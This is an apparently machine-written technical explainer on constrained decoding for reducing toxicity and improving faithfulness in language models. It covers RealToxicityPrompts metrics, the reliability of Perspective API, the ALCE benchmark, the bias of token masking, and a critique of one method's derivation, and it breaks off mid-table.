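# Constrained decoding for reducing toxicity and improving factual faithfulness in language models

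## Text generation, and how toxicity and faithfulness are measured

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Constrained decoding changes this procedure to make the finished text more likely to have a chosen property, called the constraint. The model being controlled, called the base model, keeps its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

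The two constraints that matter most here are that the text should not be toxic, meaning roughly rude, hateful or abusive, and that it should stay with the facts in a document supplied by a user or a search engine. Both are hard to enforce one token at a time, because the violation often comes several tokens later. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found 327 sentence openings from which every model they tried produced highly toxic text at least once. Some of these openings were already toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

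### From probabilities to text

Call the prompt x and the tokens after it y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole text y is the product of its next-token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prefix is the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and the continuation is the tokens that follow it. Papers usually use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

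As an invented example, suppose a model is given the prompt "My neighbour is a" and assigns the next token a probability of 0.40 for "nice", 0.25 for "total", 0.20 for "retired", 0.10 for "loud", and 0.05 for all other tokens combined. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it chooses "nice". Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities. With a beam of two, it keeps both "nice" and "total". Suppose the most probable token after "nice" is "man", at 0.30, and the most probable after "total" is "idiot", at 0.70. The two-token texts then have probabilities of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so "total idiot" ranks first. By searching more thoroughly for probable text, beam search has found an insult that greedy decoding missed, even though "total" is not insulting on its own.

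Greedy decoding and beam search return the same text every time. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. It occasionally draws improbable tokens, most of which make no sense in context, so practitioners limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it keeps "nice" and "total" and rescales their probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps four tokens here, since the first three add up to only 0.85. If "nice" alone had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, whereas top-k with k = 2 would still keep two. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens all the probabilities before the draw.

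### Where control can enter

Developers can intervene at four points: the weights, the prompt, the choice of each token, and the choice among finished texts.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Gehman and colleagues, for instance, continued training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on web text that a classifier had rated non-toxic. Prompting changes the model's input, not its weights. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) placed numbered passages before the question, told the model to answer from them and cite them, and added two worked examples.

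Controlling finished texts requires generating several complete answers and ranking them. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one whose citations scored best on an automatic check. This is best-of-N with N = 4, the simplest form of reranking, and the classifier that scores the citations is called a verifier.

Constrained decoding acts on the choice of each token. Its crudest form is masking, which Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) describe in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*. At each step, the decoder works out which next tokens the constraint still allows, sets the probability of all others to zero, rescales the rest, and draws a token. They call this myopic. In their example, a model has written "He's full of" and is about to add a swear word from a banned list. The mask blocks the swear word, but the model still has to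 finish a sentence that begins "He's full of". A method that took the whole sentence into account could have chosen different words earlier and written "He's full-time employed".

A verifier that scores finished answers can use the full text, but the system must first generate all N answers. Avoiding a bad continuation during decoding takes almost no computation, provided that the system can recognise it as bad from an unfinished sentence.

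### The toxicity test

RealToxicityPrompts is also the name of the dataset that Gehman and colleagues released, which has become the standard test of whether a method reduces toxicity. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became about 100,000 prompts, averaging 12 tokens each. Perspective rated about 22,000 of the prompts toxic on their own and 77,000 non-toxic.

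To test a model, the experimenter has it continue each prompt 25 times, by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and for up to 20 tokens. Perspective scores every continuation, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. Two summary figures follow. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Here is an invented case with three prompts and four continuations each:

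| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest | Any toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.12, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.30 | no |
| C | 0.03, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79 | 0.91 | yes |

Average maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.61. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Four of the twelve continuations are toxic, so the toxic fraction, which some benchmarks report separately, is 0.33.

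Both figures measure bad cases, not typical ones. A method that removed the toxicity from two of the three toxic continuations of prompt C, but left the one at 0.91, would not improve either figure. Both also depend on the number of draws, because a maximum over 25 samples is on average higher than a maximum over ten. Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt for one slow method, PPLM, which tends to make the method look better than it would with more draws.

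For plain GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts they reported an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48; on toxic prompts the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. The 0.48 sounds worse than it is. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity in each continuation would be enough to produce it, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. (Prompts differ in risk, so the true average per continuation must be somewhat higher.)

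Later studies keep the protocol but often use fewer prompts. Several comparisons use 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000. Tu and colleagues excluded LLaMA-2-13B-Chat from their toxicity experiment because its average maximum toxicity was already about 0.135 and its toxicity probability near 0.01. A chat model with that much safety training produces very little toxicity for a decoding method to remove, at least on these prompts.

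A model that answered every prompt with "thank you, thank you" would score low on toxicity but produce bad text, so papers also report fluency and diversity. They usually estimate fluency with perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.25 and 0.04 has a perplexity of 1 / √(0.25 × 0.04) = 10. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, though dull and repetitive text can also score low. Distinct-n measures diversity as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the length of the text. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, so its distinct-1 is 0.83.

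### What a Perspective score is worth

The toxicity test relies entirely on one classifier, Perspective. Gehman and colleagues compared its judgments with their own on 100 human-written documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. The classifier is therefore less reliable on machine-generated text, which is what the test uses it to score.

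Perspective also scores each continuation without the prompt. The words "a zoo" are harmless on their own but insulting after "My sister's new boyfriend belongs in". Its other systematic errors include a tendency to flag some dialects and any mention of minority groups.

Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrates it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the tool. They object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real collection. The objection has force. If the score is perfectly calibrated for that half-toxic mix, a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of toxicity there, but by Bayes' rule it means a 3% chance among texts of which only 3% are toxic. The 0.5 threshold is a convention,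 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 measures how often scores cross that threshold.

A more practical difficulty is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, often without telling anyone. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data with Perspective in February 2023, about two and a half years after the original scoring. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale, about 5,000 remained there.

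The scores did not all fall together, so comparisons between methods changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that had been running for about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. They also rescored UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022 whose published comparison took the scores of competing methods from an earlier paper. UDDIA's average maximum toxicity dropped from 0.332 to 0.236, again on identical text. Relative to the other methods, however, UDDIA now looked more toxic than it had when it was published, and the method of further training on non-toxic text looked less toxic.

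They advise rescoring every text in a comparison on the same date, and treating a published score as unusable for comparison if the texts behind it are not available. A gap between a method and its baseline is therefore meaningful when one team scored both at once, but a difference between figures from two papers of different years may be due entirely to changes in the classifier.

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, with no new access requests after February 2026 and no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserve a record for old texts but cannot be used to grade a new method's output. They find no satisfactory replacement. Detoxify, the open classifier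 that researchers use most, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits its notion of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's free moderation service may change while the service keeps the same name, a problem Perspective also had. Classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so the definition of toxicity depends on whoever wrote the policy.

Hartmann and colleagues also note that researchers have used Perspective's scores as training labels for toxicity models and then used Perspective to evaluate the results. This evaluation is circular, because a method that has learned Perspective's mistakes scores better for repeating them.

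### Faithfulness, factuality and ALCE

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source text, and factuality is agreement with the world. If a passage gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but it opened in 1932, the answer "1931" is faithful but false, and "1932" is true but unfaithful. A decoding method that ties a text to a document can at most make the text faithful, so whether the text is also true depends on the document.

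The main test here is ALCE, a benchmark from Gao and colleagues. A model must answer a question using retrieved 100-word passages and cite them. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, two of which, ASQA and ELI5, appear most in work on decoding. Other groups have used ALCE more than most benchmarks. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of text generation from evidence, counted nine studies that reused it and found only two benchmarks in the field that more than one study had used.

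ASQA consists of factual questions whose right answer depends on how the reader interprets them. For example, "When did the US break away from England?" can refer to the declaration of independence in July 1776 or the treaty of September 1783. The dataset lists the acceptable short answers, with their variants, and the score is the share of these answers that appear word for word in the response. A response that gives only one of two listed dates scores 50%.

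ELI5 consists of how and why questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their answers can't be scored by searching for a short string, so Gao and colleagues had an OpenAI model turn each human reference answer into three short claims. A second model, TRUE, then checks whether the response entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the response is. The score is the share of the three claims that the response entails. Gao and colleagues inspected 120 of the claims and found that 112 were relevant and faithful to the reference answer. TRUE's output matched their own judgements in 80% of 120 cases, so a lead of a point or two on ELI5 is weak evidence that one method is better.

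Both scores compare the response with a reference answer rather than with the passages, so they measure correctness, which is closer to factuality than to faithfulness. ALCE measures support separately with citation recall, the share of statements in a response that the cited passages together entail. Citation recall also uses TRUE to test entailment, and TRUE's results agreed with human annotators' judgments in 85% of cases.

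A system can do better on correctness and worse on support, or the reverse, as two of Gao and colleagues' experiments show. In one, ChatGPT answered the ELI5 questions from memory, and a retrieval program attached the best-matching passages afterwards. The answers covered 18.6% of the reference claims, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT had five passages to read, but citation recall was 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. In the other, the answer to each ASQA question was the first two sentences of the top passage. Citation recall was 98.7%, but recall of the short answers was 18.9%, less than half of ChatGPT's. A paper that reports only the recall of reference answers has therefore not measured faithfulness.

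Tu and colleagues report this kind of recall, and their main comparison includes only questions whose retrieved passages support the answer. Correctness is a closer proxy for faithfulness on these questions because the passages contain the correct answer. ChatGPT with greedy decoding scored 64.9% on the selected ELI5 questions but 21.1% on the full set, so results from the two sets should not be ranked together.

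Recall also fails to penalise false statements added to a correct answer, whichever questions are chosen. A response that dates the declaration correctly and then credits it to Napoleon gets full marks for the date. So would a response that listed forty dates including the right one, or one that mentioned the right date only to deny it. The ELI5 score doesn't penalise false additions either, because extra sentences seldom stop a text from entailing the claims it already entailed. Tu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a response may contain correct claims alongside invented ones. The ELI5 score can also underrate good answers. Gao and colleagues note that three claims from one person's answer cannot cover every good answer to an open question, so a sound explanation along different lines may score nothing. Citation recall catches many false additions, because a sentence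 that goes beyond its cited passages fails the entailment check, but this helps only in studies that ask for citations and report the figure.

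## The probability that unfinished text will satisfy a constraint

To judge unfinished text, a decoder needs the future satisfaction probability of each candidate token, which is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if the decoder picks that token and the base model writes the rest. Using this probability takes one multiplication per token, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large language model. Decoding methods therefore use a satisfaction score, which either estimates the probability or is used in its place.

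### Reweighting the next token

Write s for the prefix, v for a candidate next token, and C for the event that the finished text satisfies the constraint. Let F(s) be the future satisfaction probability after s, and F(sv) the same probability once v has joined the prefix. By Bayes' rule,

p(v | s, C) = p(v | s) × F(sv) / F(s)

The left-hand side is the probability that v comes next, given that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. F(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can ignore it. The decoder multiplies each token's base probability by F(sv) and rescales the products to add up to 1. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls F the expected attribute probability, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls it the survival probability.

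Suppose the base model has written "My boss is" and will continue with either "such" or "often". Neither word is toxic, but suppose half of the texts that begin "My boss is such" turn into insults, compared with a tenth of those that begin "My boss is often".

| Token | Base probability | F | Product | After reweighting | With a control weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| such | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
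| often | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

"Such" is more likely under the base model, but "often" is more likely after reweighting. The two products add up to 0.66, which is the chance of a non-toxic text without reweighting. If the decoder reweights only this step, the chance rises to 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.72. With a control weight of 3, the decoder cubes F, so it multiplies by 0.5³ and 0.9³, and the chance rises to about 0.82. No control weight could raise it above 0.9, because even "often" leads to an insult one time in ten.

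Only the ratios between the candidates' scores affect the output. If an estimator gave both tokens a score of 0.7, their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.42 and 0.28, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. If it returned half of every true value, the result would be the same as with the true values, because the common factor cancels. An estimator can therefore be roughly right for every prefix and still be useless. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) constructs such a case. The base model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the goal is to favour texts with more 1s. The estimator scores each prefix without its newest token. Its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but both candidates always get the same score, so the base model's probabilities don't change.

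### A sum over every continuation

To compute F(sv) exactly, one would have to consider every continuation c that the base model might write:

F(sv) = Σ p(c | sv) × q(svc)

Here q is the verifier's score for the finished text, which is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint, 0 if it does not, or a probability in between. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, allows roughly 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens.

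If each token depended only on the one before it, a program could simplify this sum by working backwards from the end of the text and storing one value for each possible last token at each position. It could reuse each value for every prefix that ended in that token at that position. But a large language model's next token depends on the whole prefix, so two prefixes that end in the same token can be likely to continue in quite different ways, and the program can't use one stored value for both.

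Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that there is unlikely to be an efficient general way to compute the probability that a text will satisfy a constraint, even when the constraint is only that the text be exactly L tokens long. They imagine a model that first writes a string of random bits, each of which sets one variable in a logical formula to true or false. If the bits make the formula true, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds another symbol before ending the text. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that the text ends immediately after the bits is the share of all possible settings that make the formula true. Computing this probability would give the number of solutions to the formula, and counting those solutions is a #P-hard problem with no known efficient general method. The proof concerns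 the worst case, so it doesn't show that every constraint is hard for every model. For instance, a required opening is easy to satisfy because the decoder can write it and continue from there.

Toxicity and faithfulness add a second difficulty. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that the verifier for such a constraint is usually a neural network that reads the whole text. They know of no efficient way to update its output for a prefix after each new token. Even with a much simpler base model, an exact calculation would require running the verifier on every possible continuation.

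### Conditioning and masking

If a decoder did have the exact F and reweighted at every step, it would never violate a yes-or-no constraint. The probability of a finished text y would be its base probability multiplied by a chain of ratios:

F(y₁)/F(start) × F(y₁y₂)/F(y₁) × … × F(y)/F(all but the last token)

Everything cancels except F(y)/F(start). For a finished text, F(y) is 1 or 0, so a forbidden text gets probability 0 and every permitted text gets its base probability divided by the constant F(start). If the base model gives one permitted text twice the probability of another, the controlled model does too. The result is the conditional distribution, which is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint.

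Rejection sampling produces the same distribution without F. It generates a whole text, discards it if it violates the constraint, and tries again. On average this takes 1/F(start) attempts, which is 1.5 in the example about the boss. It is impractical when the model rarely satisfies the constraint. If 20 coin flips must all come up heads, rejection sampling needs about a million attempts on average, while a decoder that can compute F picks heads 20 times. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a more efficient exact sampler of this kind.

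Masking also guarantees that no forbidden text gets through, provided that the text reaches a valid end, but it samples from a different distribution than exact reweighting does. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give an example in which a three-bit text must contain exactly one 1. If the base model treats all strings as equally likely, then 100, 010 and 001 should each have a probability of 1/3. Under masking, both values are allowed for the first bit, so it is 1 half the time. As a result, 100 gets a probability of 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each. Exact reweighting corrects this at the first bit. After a 1, only one of the four possible endings is valid, so F is 1/4. After a 0, two are valid, so F is 1/2. The decoder therefore picks 0 twice as often as 1.

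The distortion can reverse the model's ranking of two outputs. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants soccer shoes from a shop that stocks "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but no new shoes. The base model gives the gloves a probability of 0.06 and the used shoes 0.324. Its most likely first word is "soccer", at 0.6, because it gives "soccer shoes" a high probability. The mask allows "soccer" but then blocks "shoes", leaving only "gloves". The gloves end up with a probability of 0.6 and the used shoes with 0.36.

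Masking treats F as 1 for every token from which the constraint can still be satisfied, however unlikely that is, and as 0 for every other token. This does no harm when all the allowed tokens have the same F, but it introduces bias when F varies among them, as *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) explains. Ye and colleagues prove that for any share of the base model's probability that a constraint excludes, some model and constraint produce a distortion at least on the order of ln(1/(1 − share)). They therefore call the bias universal, which overstates the result, because the theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists for each share, and the distortion may be mild in many ordinary cases.

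Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking is often blamed for damage it did not cause. They compared masked and unmasked decoding with the same prompt and answer format, on a task of joining the last letters of several names. The mask acted only on a second step, which extracted the answer from the model's free reasoning. Masking raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for all six models. They prove that masking divides the base probability of each allowed text by the share of probability that survived the mask at each step. No share exceeds 1, so the probability of a correct answer cannot fall. This is also true in the shoe example, where both texts became more likely, but the wrong one gained more because the divisor was 0.1 for the gloves and 0.9 for the used shoes. Any gain for the correct answer helps when there is only one, but relative probabilities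 matter more in open-ended text, which has many acceptable versions.

### Banning words on Llama 3

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether this distortion matters for toxicity. Their constraint was a list of banned swear words and slurs, and their base model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The baseline, word banning, is masking with this list. Their own method, locally constrained resampling, tries to approximate the conditional distribution in four steps:

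1. The base model writes a complete sentence, which may contain a banned word.
2. For each position in that sentence, the program calculates how probable every alternative token would be if all the other tokens stayed as they are. It then treats the positions as independent of one another, which gives a crude model of similar sentences.
3. With independent positions, the program can condition exactly on the banned list, and it draws new sentences that all obey it.
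4. It weights each new sentence by comparing its probability under the base model with the probability that the procedure would produce it, and draws the final output according to these weights.

The fourth step corrects for the crude model in the second. With enough samples, the output approaches the true conditional distribution. The results on RealToxicityPrompts were:

| | Llama 3 8B | Word banning | Resampling |
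|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, all prompts | 14.26% | 12.47% | 11.04% |
| Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | 38.30% | 32.43% | 28.00% |
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 7.60% | 6.93% | 6.35% |
| Average maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Perplexity | 14.45 | 14.50 | 14.50 |

Resampling and word banning both keep the model from writing any listed word, so the difference in toxicity between them comes from what it writes instead. On toxic prompts, resampling cut toxicity probability by 10.3 points and word banning by 5.9, at the same perplexity, as one would expect if word banning often leaves the model with an opening like "He's full of". On non-toxic prompts, the difference was only about half a point. Most of the toxicity remains under both methods because a text can be abusive without using a listed word, and even perfect conditioning on the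 word list would not remove it. The paper gives the number of continuations per prompt as 5 in one place and 25 in another, so its percentages can safely be compared with each other but not with those of other studies.

### The same quantity in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a common way to fine-tune a language model towards a goal, reaches the same quantity from another direction. The model writes texts, a reward function r scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that reward alone would collapse the model onto a narrow set of texts. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximise

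average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each text y a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model p as the prior and the reward r as the evidence.

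If the reward is 0 for a text that satisfies the constraint and minus infinity for one that doesn't, the exponential is 1 or 0, and the best model is again the conditional distribution. Fine-tuning changes the weights to approximate this distribution, while constrained decoding approximates sampling from it using the original weights.

The value function in reinforcement learning measures how good a position is, given what is likely to follow. Here the position is a prefix s, and a formula in Rohatgi and colleagues gives its value as β log F(s). F(s) is the average of F(sv) over the base model's next tokens v, just as 0.66 was the average of 0.5 and 0.9 in the example. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive this recursion for what they call optimal twist functions, which equal F up to a constant. A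 predictor can therefore be trained on its own estimates one token later, before the text is finished.

Some methods with a value function target a distribution other than the conditional one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the penalty to each token separately. The best rule then multiplies the base probability by exp(λV), where V is the expected reward and λ is the control weight. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V equals F. With λ = 1, "such" and "often" each get a probability of almost exactly 0.50, whereas exact conditioning gives 0.45 and 0.55. A token certain to lead to failure also keeps some probability, because its base probability is multiplied by exp(0), which is 1.

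With the exact F, only a control weight of 1 gives exact conditioning on a yes-or-no constraint. A weight of 3 at every step would favour safe openings more than the conditional distribution does. It can still work better when the estimated score understates the differences between openings. If an estimator returned the cube root of every true value, a weight of 3 would correct the error exactly.

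### How estimates go wrong

Small errors can also add up over a long text. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the constraint forbids c. The true F is the same after a as after b, so the decoder should pick each with probability 0.5. Suppose the estimator overestimates F by 10% for every prefix that ends in a. The decoder then picks a with probability 0.524. Over 400 letters, it writes about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of nearly one standard deviation. The text still never contains a c, but its distribution drifts away from the one the decoder was meant to sample. Rohatgi and colleagues address this with a decoder that sometimes deletes tokens and tries again.

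The kind of error in an estimate depends on its source. The quickest source to set up is a language model that scores how well the unfinished text fits a constraint written in words. This score measures how strongly the text and the constraint are associated, which need not match how often the base model's continuations satisfy the constraint.

A predictor trained on unfinished texts with known outcomes, as in the 2021 method FUDGE, is trained to estimate the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, but it has to learn implicitly how texts tend to continue. Mudgal and colleagues show that this training targets the correct value function if the base model wrote the training texts. A predictor trained on human writing learns how people finish sentences, which may differ from how the base model finishes them.

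Sampling avoids this mismatch because the base model generates the trial continuations and the verifier checks them. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and requires a lot of computation. If one token leads to toxic text 1% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the decoder samples 25 continuations for each, there is about a 22% chance that none of the 50 is toxic. Both tokens then get a perfect score, and the decoder changes nothing. Testing 50 candidate tokens this way at each of 20 steps would take 25,000 continuations.

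The remaining option is to compute the sum exactly for a simpler model. TRACE, for example, uses a hidden Markov model, in which the text so far affects the rest only through a limited number of hidden states, so the backwards calculation works again. The result has no sampling noise, but it is a probability under the simpler model, so its accuracy depends on how closely that model approximates the base model. The verifier must also be simple, since Weng and colleagues note that an arbitrary neural classifier would make the sum intractable.

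## Scoring a constraint written in plain language

Training a predictor for a new constraint takes labelled texts. Tu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research avoid this training by writing the constraint as a sentence and using an existing language model to score how well the sentence fits the text so far. Their method needs only a small set of examples to choose the control weight. They released it in December 2023 and presented it at a conference in 2024.

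### The score

For toxicity, the constraint is the sentence "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", which closely follows Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment. For making a model use certain keywords, the constraint is "This will be a sentence with these concepts:" followed by the keywords. For question answering, it can be a whole retrieved passage.

Let C be the constraint text, |C| its length in tokens, and y the output so far. The score is

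R(y, C) = log p(C | y, separator) / |C|

To compute the score R, the program puts an end-of-sequence token after the unfinished output, appends the constraint, and reads off the probability the model gives each token of the constraint. R is the average log probability of these tokens, so it is high when the constraint is a likely continuation under the model. A constraint with several parts can have a score for each part, and the decoder adds them up.

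Dividing by |C| stops constraints from getting very low scores just because they are long, but it also shrinks the differences between candidate tokens. In the earlier example, the base model has written "My boss is" and gives "such" a probability of 0.6 and "often" 0.4. Suppose the rude sentence has 12 tokens and is ten times as probable after "such" as after "often". With a control weight of 1, the decoder penalises "such" by a factor of only 10^(1/12), or 1.21, and its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.55. With a control weight of 12, the factor is the full 10 and the probability falls to 0.13. A weight of about 3 would match the 0.45 from exact reweighting here, but the next prefix might need a different weight.

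Tu and colleagues also describe a variant in which the program puts a yes-or-no question to the model:

R = log [ p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No")) ]

This score is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, so it has the form of a log probability. But its accuracy depends on how well the model can answer the question from an unfinished text.

### What the derivation justifies

If C is an event, such as "the finished text is not toxic", and x is the prompt, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a finished text y as

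log p(y | x, C) = log p(y | x) + log p(C | x, y) − log p(C | x)

The last term is the same for every y, so the decoder can omit it. This is the reweighting rule from the previous section, applied to whole texts. Tu and colleagues derive a similar formula in a different way, but two steps in their derivation are weak.

They begin with the base model's next-token probability, p(yₜ | earlier output, x), and treat the prompt as the evidence. Bayes' rule makes this proportional to

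p(yₜ | earlier output) × p(x | output including yₜ)

They then replace x with the constraint in the second factor but put the prompt back into the first, a step they mark as an approximation. They add that the constraint can be the prompt itself, in which case the prompt counts twice. Suppose two next words are equally likely without the prompt, and the prompt is three times as probable after the first word as after the second. Proper conditioning gives the words probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Counting the prompt twice gives odds of nine to one, or probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

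In question answering, a passage is also counted twice when it serves as the constraint and already appears in the prompt. This may help a model that gives too little weight to its passages. But it strengthens the prompt's influence, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how strong that influence should be. A constraint that adds something new to the prompt, such as a ban on rudeness, does not have this problem.

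The other weak step is a sum. The derivation ends by adding a score at every token, so a text of 20 tokens collects 20 scores. In the exact formula, the constraint counts once. The decoding rule that Tu and colleagues actually state also counts it once:

log p(y | x) + λ × R(y, C)

where λ is the control weight. At each step, the score of the longer text replaces the score of the shorter one. The rule is therefore closer to Bayes' rule than the derivation that is meant to support it.

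R differs from the future satisfaction probability. R is based on the probability that a particular sentence directly follows the current text, while the future satisfaction probability averages over all possible continuations. The two could rise and fall together, because a model trained on many rude comments may assign the word "rude" a higher probability after one. But they could also diverge, because people seldom follow an insult with a sentence announcing that it will be rude. Many developers also use the end-of-sequence token in training to separate unrelated documents, which would teach a model to expect little connection between the text before it and the text after it.

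The method does not look at any continuation, despite the word "anticipatory" in the paper's title and the name "future constraint satisfaction" for the score. Only the wording of the constraint ("This will be…") refers to the future. Weng and colleagues nevertheless list it among methods that sample future text. In methods that do look ahead, as Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, the model writes several more tokens after each candidate, and a reward function scores the extended text. One well-known example is *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (2021), which Tu and colleagues reimplemented as a comparison for their keyword task.

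### The sign of the toxicity score

The toxicity sentence describes what the text should avoid, so a high R is bad. The decoder must therefore subtract the score, whereas it would add the score for a keyword constraint. The paper's formulas don't show this reversal. Its rule for testing the score is also backwards, because it gives a model a point when the less toxic text of a pair gets the higher score for the toxicity sentence. The 2023 version has the same rule. Toxicity fell in the experiments, so they probably used the right sign, and the error is probably in the notation.

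Reversing the sign still doesn't turn the score into a probability of non-toxicity. Suppose, generously, that the probability of the rude sentence after a token exactly equalled the chance that the token leads to toxic text. Exact reweighting would multiply each token's base probability by one minus that chance. Subtracting the logarithm divides by the chance instead. The table shows how much each rule would favour the safer of two tokens, if the control weight cancelled the division by |C|:

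| Chance of toxicity after each token | Exact reweighting | Subtracted score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1.01 times | 10 times |

Both tokens in the second row are nearly harmless, and the exact rule barely distinguishes them. The subtracted score makes a larger correction there than in the first row, where the danger is real. A smaller control weight would reduce both corrections, but the one in the second row would still be larger. A decoder using this score would therefore interfere with many choices that have little to do with toxicity, which could make its output less varied or less fluent.

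The yes-or-no variant avoids this problem. If the question is whether the text will be rude, the normalised probability of "No" equals one minus that of "Yes", so the decoder can use the logarithm of the "No" probability directly.

### Searching with the score

For keywords and question answering, Tu and colleagues use a modified beam search. With a beam of k partial texts, the program:

1. Extends the partial texts by one token and keeps the 2k extensions with the highest total probability under the base model.
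2. Computes R for each of these and adds λR to the logarithm of its total probability.
3. Keeps the best k and repeats, until the texts end or reach a length limit.
4. Returns the finished text with the highest combined score.

The paper illustrates the idea with a sentence that must contain "car", "drive" and "snow". After "I drive my car during the", the base model prefers "summer", but "winter" makes "snow" easier to work in. With invented numbers, a beam of two, a control weight of 2, and a single partial text for simplicity, the step might look like this:

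| Next word | Probability | Its logarithm | R | Combined score |
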